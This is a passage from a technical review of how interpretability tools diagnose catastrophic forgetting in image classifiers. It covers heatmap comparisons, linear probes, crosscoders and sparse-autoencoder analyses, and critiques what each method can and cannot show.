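Bayle, Mermillod and French (2025), in *Are Current Continual Learning Methods Truly Agnostic?*, illustrate the general point with white horses and white unicorns. A network that only has to tell these two apart needs only the horn. Both have the same legs, mane and tail, so training does not reward the network for using them. If a later task adds cows, the network may confuse them with horses, even though it has not forgotten any feature it used to recognise horses.

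They tested the idea on CIFAR-10 by training a convolutional network to tell aeroplanes from birds (92.02% accuracy) and, separately, aeroplanes from frogs (94.3%). For the same photographs of aeroplanes, they computed the gradient, averaged it over five training runs, and displayed it as a map. The steepest areas differed between the two pairings, so they concluded that the network used different features of aeroplanes in each case.

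The conclusion is plausible, but Bayle and colleagues compare the maps only by eye and do not show how much they vary when the pairing stays the same. The two pairings were also trained separately, not as successive tasks, so the experiment shows how the features for a class depend on what it is paired with, but not how they change when tasks are learned in sequence.

Another of their experiments shows that a network can discard information it has never needed. They generated 50,000 images of random pixels and divided them into two classes with a linear rule. A convolutional network trained on the raw images reached 80.63% accuracy, while classifiers given only the features from a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet stayed close to chance. In the fire engine example, a probe could always read $b$ because it had access to the input, but a probe on a late layer of a real network can fail even if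 the network has never forgotten anything.

### Early comparisons of heatmaps

The first attempts to explain forgetting used heatmaps of given photographs. In *Explaining How Deep Neural Networks Forget by Deep Visualization*, Giang Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2020) built the Catastrophic Forgetting Dissector, a tool to find which part of a network forgets. They studied a ResNet-50 inside a photo-captioning system that first learned 19 object classes and then five more, one at a time.

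The Dissector uses prediction difference analysis, which removes small patches of a photograph and records how much the activation of a channel changes. The result is a map of the areas that support the activation and those that count against it. ResNet-50 has five blocks of layers, and the tool treats each as follows:

1. In the old network, find the channel whose map best matches a human-drawn outline of the object.
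2. In the new network, find the channel whose map best matches the map from step 1.
3. Record how far these two maps overlap.

The measure of overlap is

$$\mathrm{IoU}(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|},$$

the area that both maps cover divided by the area that at least one of them covers. The block with the steepest fall from the block before it counts as the one that forgets most. For a photograph of a bird, the overlap fell from 0.642 in the second block to 0.388 in the third. The third block also came out as the most forgetful over photographs of 12 classes.

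The new network's maps matched the human outlines about as well as the old network's did, even though its captions had become much worse. Someone who looked only at the new heatmaps would have seen them fall on the right object and might have concluded that the network still worked well. The maps probably matched the outlines partly because the best of many channels was picked, and at least one was likely to fit.

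To test the diagnosis, Giang Nguyen and colleagues froze the blocks before the third while the network learned the new classes. They scored the captions with CIDEr, which compares them with human-written captions.

| Training on the new classes | CIDEr, old classes | CIDEr, new classes |
|---|---|---|
| All weights free | 4.9 | 17.9 |
| First block frozen | 7.9 | 23.4 |
| Second block frozen | 7.4 | 24.0 |
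| Third block frozen | 6.8 | 20.7 |
| All blocks before the third frozen | 9.5 | 26.1 |
| Learning without Forgetting | 9.7 | 16.1 |

Learning without Forgetting, a standard method, trains the new network to reproduce the old one's outputs on new data. Freezing the early blocks did nearly as well as this method on old classes and much better on new ones. But freezing any single block also helped, so the improvement is only moderate evidence that the tool had identified the right blocks to freeze. An earlier version of the work, *Dissecting Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning by Deep Visualization* (2020), recommended freezing the most changeable block itself. In the later results, freezing only the third block helped less than freezing any other single block.

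Ebrahimi, Petryk and colleagues (2020), in *Remembering for the Right Reasons*, used heatmaps to prevent forgetting. Along with each photograph kept for replay, their method stores the saliency map $\hat M$ that the network produced when it had just learned the photograph's task. Later training adds a penalty on any drift away from that map,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[ \lVert M_\theta(x) - \hat M(x) \rVert_1 \right],$$

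where $M_\theta(x)$ is the map under the current weights. The best results came from Grad-CAM, which weights each channel of a late layer by its average gradient and adds the channels up. For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, this gives a map of only 7 by 7 values, which takes up 196 bytes.

The penalty improved accuracy by an average of 2 to 4% across several continual learning methods, on CIFAR-100 and on 100 classes of ImageNet. Without it, the maps drifted as forgetting increased. This links stable maps with stable predictions, but the penalty also restricts the network in general, which could reduce forgetting by itself. A stable map also shows only that the network still uses evidence from the same place. A network that switched from using the colour of a fire engine's door to using the lettering on it could produce nearly the same 7 by 7 map.

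### What linear probes recover

A linear probe, a linear classifier trained on a network's internal activations, tests whether the information for an earlier task is still present. In *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020) trained a network on one task and then another, which lowered its accuracy on the first by up to 40%. They then trained a probe for the first task. For two of their three architectures, ResNet and VGG, the probe was only about 1% less accurate than the network had been before forgetting. The probe relied mostly on the final layers before the second task and more on earlier layers afterwards.

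On this evidence, much apparent forgetting is a failure to use information the network still holds. But a probe is trained on labelled examples of the old task, so it can learn the task afresh from general features such as edges and textures. Showing that the network has retained something would require comparing the result with a probe on a network that never learned the old task.

A network's activations can also change without it forgetting anything. *Learning continually with representational drift* (2025) uses "representational drift" to mean only changes in how a network represents a task that do not affect its performance on it. Some change may even be useful. In *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift* (2026), replay with an added constraint that held the first task's activations in place suppressed drift, but the network then learned new tasks less well. A method that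 only measures how much a class image or heatmap has changed cannot distinguish harmless drift from forgetting.

### Fading, rotation and misaligned readout

Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, describe forgetting at the level of single features. They assume that a layer's activation vector is a sum of feature directions $\phi_i$, each multiplied by the amount $f_i(x)$ of that feature in the image:

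$$h(x) = \sum_i f_i(x)\, \phi_i.$$

Later layers read the features with weight vectors $w$, and the dot product $\gamma_i = w \cdot \phi_i$ measures how strongly a readout responds to feature $i$. Training on a new task can shorten a feature's vector $\phi_i$ (fading) or rotate it. Either change can misalign an old readout, so that it responds too weakly, too strongly or to the wrong feature.

The fire engine example shows why the distinction matters. Let shape have the direction $(1, 0)$ throughout. The score can lose its dependence on colour in three ways:

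| What changes | Direction of colour | Readout $w$ | Score | Can a new readout restore the old score? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $(0, 1)$ | $(2, 1)$ | $2a + b$ | – |
| Colour fades completely | $(0, 0)$ | $(2, 1)$ | $2a$ | No |
| Colour rotates | $(-0.45, 0.89)$ | $(2, 1)$ | $2a$ | Yes, with $(2, 2.12)$ |
| The readout changes | $(0, 1)$ | $(2, 0)$ | $2a$ | Yes, with $(2, 1)$ |

In the last three rows, the score is the same function of the image, so class images, the difference search and heatmaps of the score give identical results for all three. Yet the colour cannot be recovered in one case and is easy to recover in the others. Telling the cases apart requires examining the activations.

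How cleanly a layer represents a feature depends on its overlap with the others. Masip and colleagues measure this with the allocated capacity,

$$C_i = \frac{(\phi_i \cdot \phi_i)^2}{\sum_j (\phi_i \cdot \phi_j)^2},$$

which is 1 if the feature is at right angles to all others and falls as they overlap. In the rotated case, the capacity of colour is $1 / (1 + 0.2) = 0.83$. Fading lowers the capacity only of features that already overlap with others. They state that a perfect linear readout requires a capacity of 1, but the readout $(2, 2.12)$ works perfectly at 0.83, because two features in two dimensions can always be separated unless they lie on one line. Overlap does real harm when a layer holds more features than it has units, since there is then generally no readout that cancels all the unwanted ones.

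For a simplified model with one readout, they derive how a training step on a new task moves a feature on average:

$$\Delta \phi_i = -\eta \left( \sum_j \gamma_j\, \mathbb{E}[f_i f_j] - \mathbb{E}[y f_i] \right) w.$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, $y$ is the correct output, and the averages are over the new task's images. If a feature never occurs in those images, both terms in the brackets are zero and the feature does not change unless weight decay shrinks it. Features that occur in the new images but do not help with the new task are more likely to be lost, because nothing in training preserves them.

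Masip and colleagues simulated this with 80 known features in a layer of 20 units and five tasks in a row. When the tasks had no features in common, there was almost no forgetting. When the tasks shared all their features, the network lost 21% of its original performance if the features kept the same meaning, 33% if their meaning was reversed, and 36% if the old features were irrelevant to the new task. When the features kept their meaning, a newly trained probe lost almost no performance. The old readouts no longer decoded the features correctly because the features had grown stronger and the readouts had adapted to weaker ones.

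### Tracing features through a sequence of tasks

In a real network, nobody knows the features in advance. Masip and colleagues look for them with a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that handles several versions of a network at once. Let $h^t(x)$ be the activations after task $t$. The crosscoder combines all the versions into one list of features and rebuilds each version separately:

$$f(x) = g\left( \sum_t W^t_{\text{enc}}\, h^t(x) + b_{\text{enc}} \right), \qquad \hat h^t(x) = W^t_{\text{dec}}\, f(x) + b^t_{\text{dec}}.$$

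The function $g$ keeps only the strongest features. Column $i$ of $W^t_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of feature $i$ after task $t$, so comparing column $i$ across successive tasks shows whether the feature has shrunk or changed direction.

They applied this to a small vision transformer that learned CIFAR-10 in five tasks of two classes each, starting with dogs and trucks, then cats and cars. Each task had its own output layer, so the network never had to choose between classes from different tasks. The crosscoder had 192 features, six of them active at a time. For each task, they tracked the five features that best predicted the label and that the output layer relied on most. They repeated the experiment with four random seeds.

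Accuracy on each task fell as the network learned later ones. The important features mostly grew weaker while the overlap between features stayed largely stable, so fading seemed to be the main cause of the drop. However, the first task's features grew stronger after the network learned the second task, probably because both tasks separate an animal from a vehicle. With a single output layer for all ten classes, the features faded less and overlapped more. Earlier layers represented the old features more strongly as training went on, which conflicts with previous findings that these layers hardly change.

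To check whether misaligned readouts could explain the forgetting, Masip and colleagues built a new output layer by adding up the current feature directions, each weighted by its original importance. This restored accuracy on the first task but did little for the others, and they take this result as further evidence of fading.

This test can fail even when the information is intact, because the direction that describes a feature is not necessarily the best one for reading it, as Haufe and colleagues showed with patterns and filters. In the rotated case above, adding the two directions with weights 2 and 1 gives the readout $(1.55, 0.89)$, which responds to colour with a weight of only 0.11. The readout $(2, 2.12)$ would restore the full weight of 1. The shrinking directions are therefore better evidence of fading than the failed repair is. Masip and colleagues call the case study preliminary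 and note that crosscoder features are approximations that may vary between runs.

Many of the crosscoder features that were important for the first task seemed to respond to backgrounds such as asphalt and grass, judging by the photographs that strongly activated them. These features stayed active in later tasks, but their relation to the labels changed. Some of what the network forgot about dogs and trucks may have been knowledge about the backgrounds in their photographs.

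### Deleted or only hard to read

Filus, Corizzo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost or Hidden?*, ask a different question about the same problem. They want to know how many of a task's features are still accessible after later training. Their procedure for a ResNet-18 is as follows:

1. After task $t$, train a sparse autoencoder on the activations $h_t(x)$ and keep it fixed. Each of its features serves as a stand-in for a concept.
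2. Call a concept active if it exceeds its own average value on at least 5% of the task's training images.
3. After later tasks, feed the new activations for the same images into the old autoencoder, and count the concepts that are no longer active.
4. Fit a linear translation from the new activations to the old ones, and count the concepts that become active again.
5. For concepts that disappeared, train a linear classifier to predict from the new activations whether the concept was present in each image.

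The translation in step 4 minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\, \lVert W h_{t+s}(x) + b - h_t(x) \rVert^2,$$

where $h_{t+s}$ are the activations after $s$ further tasks. The procedure sorts the concepts as follows:

| Outcome | Condition |
|---|---|
| Retained | Active before and after the later training |
| Seemingly deleted | Active before, inactive afterwards |
| Recovered | Seemingly deleted, but active again after translation |
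| Decodable | Not active after translation, but a classifier can predict it with an F1 score above 0 |
| Lost | Neither recovered nor decodable |

The F1 score combines the share of a classifier's positive answers that are right with the share of positive cases that it finds. It runs from 0 to 1.

Filus and colleagues compared four ways of training. Plain training does nothing against forgetting. Elastic weight consolidation penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. DER++ replays stored examples and also tries to reproduce the network's earlier outputs for them. The fourth is Learning without Forgetting. On CIFAR-10, split into two tasks of five classes, the accuracies (in per cent) were:

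| Training | First task, just learned | First task, after the second | Second task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 93.30 | 66.94 | 96.36 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 72.34 | 46.08 | 88.96 |
| DER++ | 93.42 | 85.58 | 96.48 |
| Learning without Forgetting | 91.36 | 90.82 | 95.32 |

Plain training and elastic weight consolidation had the highest shares of seemingly deleted concepts. Translation recovered many of these concepts, and almost all of them for Learning without Forgetting on a set of 40 ImageNet classes. A more flexible, nonlinear translation did no better, so the recoverable part of the change seems mostly linear. Over ten tasks, the share of deleted concepts rose with each task, and for most methods translation gradually recovered fewer of them.

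Elastic weight consolidation lost 26 points of accuracy on the first task and DER++ lost 8, yet the vanished concepts were easier to predict from the activations under elastic weight consolidation. A network can therefore stay accurate on an earlier task while reorganising its features, or lose accuracy while keeping them.

No concept met the condition for "lost", but that condition is extremely strict. It requires an F1 score of 0, which a classifier gets only if it never correctly detects the concept. If a concept is present in 10% of images, a classifier that labels every image "present" is right 10% of the time and finds every case, which gives an F1 score of 0.18. Filus and colleagues acknowledge that a very low score may mean the concept is only marginally recoverable. Their examples range from a concept for bison with an F1 score of 0.8 to a mixture of cats and cars with 0.28.

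One 2026 study finds that features fade and the other finds that most of them can be recovered, but the studies used different networks and data, and their tests differ in strength. A fitted translation can restore a faded feature by multiplying it by ten, provided noise and other features do not obscure it. The output layer that Masip and colleagues assembled could not make such corrections. A feature can therefore be too weak for the current classifier to use but still be available to a new one.

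Protecting such features during training tests more directly whether they matter. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Induce Local Geometry for Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting*, Faber, Filus and Pawela (2026) find the directions to which a sparse autoencoder responds most strongly at each stored image, and penalise later changes along those directions. With a pretrained vision transformer and CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, the full method reached 76.01%, 12.15 points more than the best conventional method they tested. With neither replay nor the constraints from earlier tasks, it reached only 27.57%, and replay accounts for most of the difference. The full method also stores more old images than its competitors. The results show that protecting these directions can help alongside replay, but not that losing them is the main cause of forgetting.

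### Class images before and after a task

No published study seems to apply activation maximisation to the same class before and after a new task and measure the change, although one may exist in a neighbouring field such as transfer learning. The 2020 work on the Dissector cites activation maximisation but uses heatmaps. Filus and colleagues compare the nine real photographs that most activate a concept before a task with the nine that do so afterwards, and judge the similarity by eye. The photographs for a penguin concept still showed penguins after the task, but a set that had shown bison now also included a girl in a sombrero. *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation* (Lim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) uses a sparse autoencoder to study how CLIP's concepts influence classification when people adapt the model to a new purpose.

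Such a study would first have to establish how much class images vary with the random start alone, since a difference between the "before" and "after" images means little unless it exceeds that variation. Scoring each image in both networks would also help. In the fire engine example, the old class image scores 2.24 in the old classifier and 1.79 in the new one, a loss of 20%, while the new image scores 2 in both. A viewer might not notice this loss in the pictures. The most convincing check would be to plant a cue that is useful in the first task but not in the second, and see which method detects the change.

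Methods that synthesise an image can work without old photographs, but they need a saved copy of the old network.

| Method | Objective | Data needed | What it detects | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the old task | None; counts correct labels | Labelled old photographs | Whether predictions have become worse | Misses losses that the test photographs do not expose |
| Class images before and after | Maximise each class score separately | Both networks | Large changes in what raises the score | Misses small features and a uniform weakening; varies with the starting image |
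| Old minus new | Maximise the drop in the class's log-probability | Both networks | Inputs on which the class has lost most | Can return noise or inputs that never occur |
| Heatmaps before and after | Divide up or differentiate the score of a given photograph | Both networks, old photographs | Changes in where the evidence lies | Misses features absent from the photographs, and changes of feature in the same place |
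| Linear probe | Minimise the classification error of a new readout | New network, labelled old photographs | Whether information for the task is still available | Can find information that the classifier does not use or never learned |
| Crosscoder | Rebuild the activations of all versions from shared sparse features | All saved versions, photographs from all tasks | Fading, rotation and overlap of features | Features are approximate and may depend on the run |
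| Fixed sparse autoencoder with translation | Map new activations onto old ones | Both networks, old photographs | Which old features a linear map can recover | Counts barely predictable features as decodable; recoverable does not mean used |
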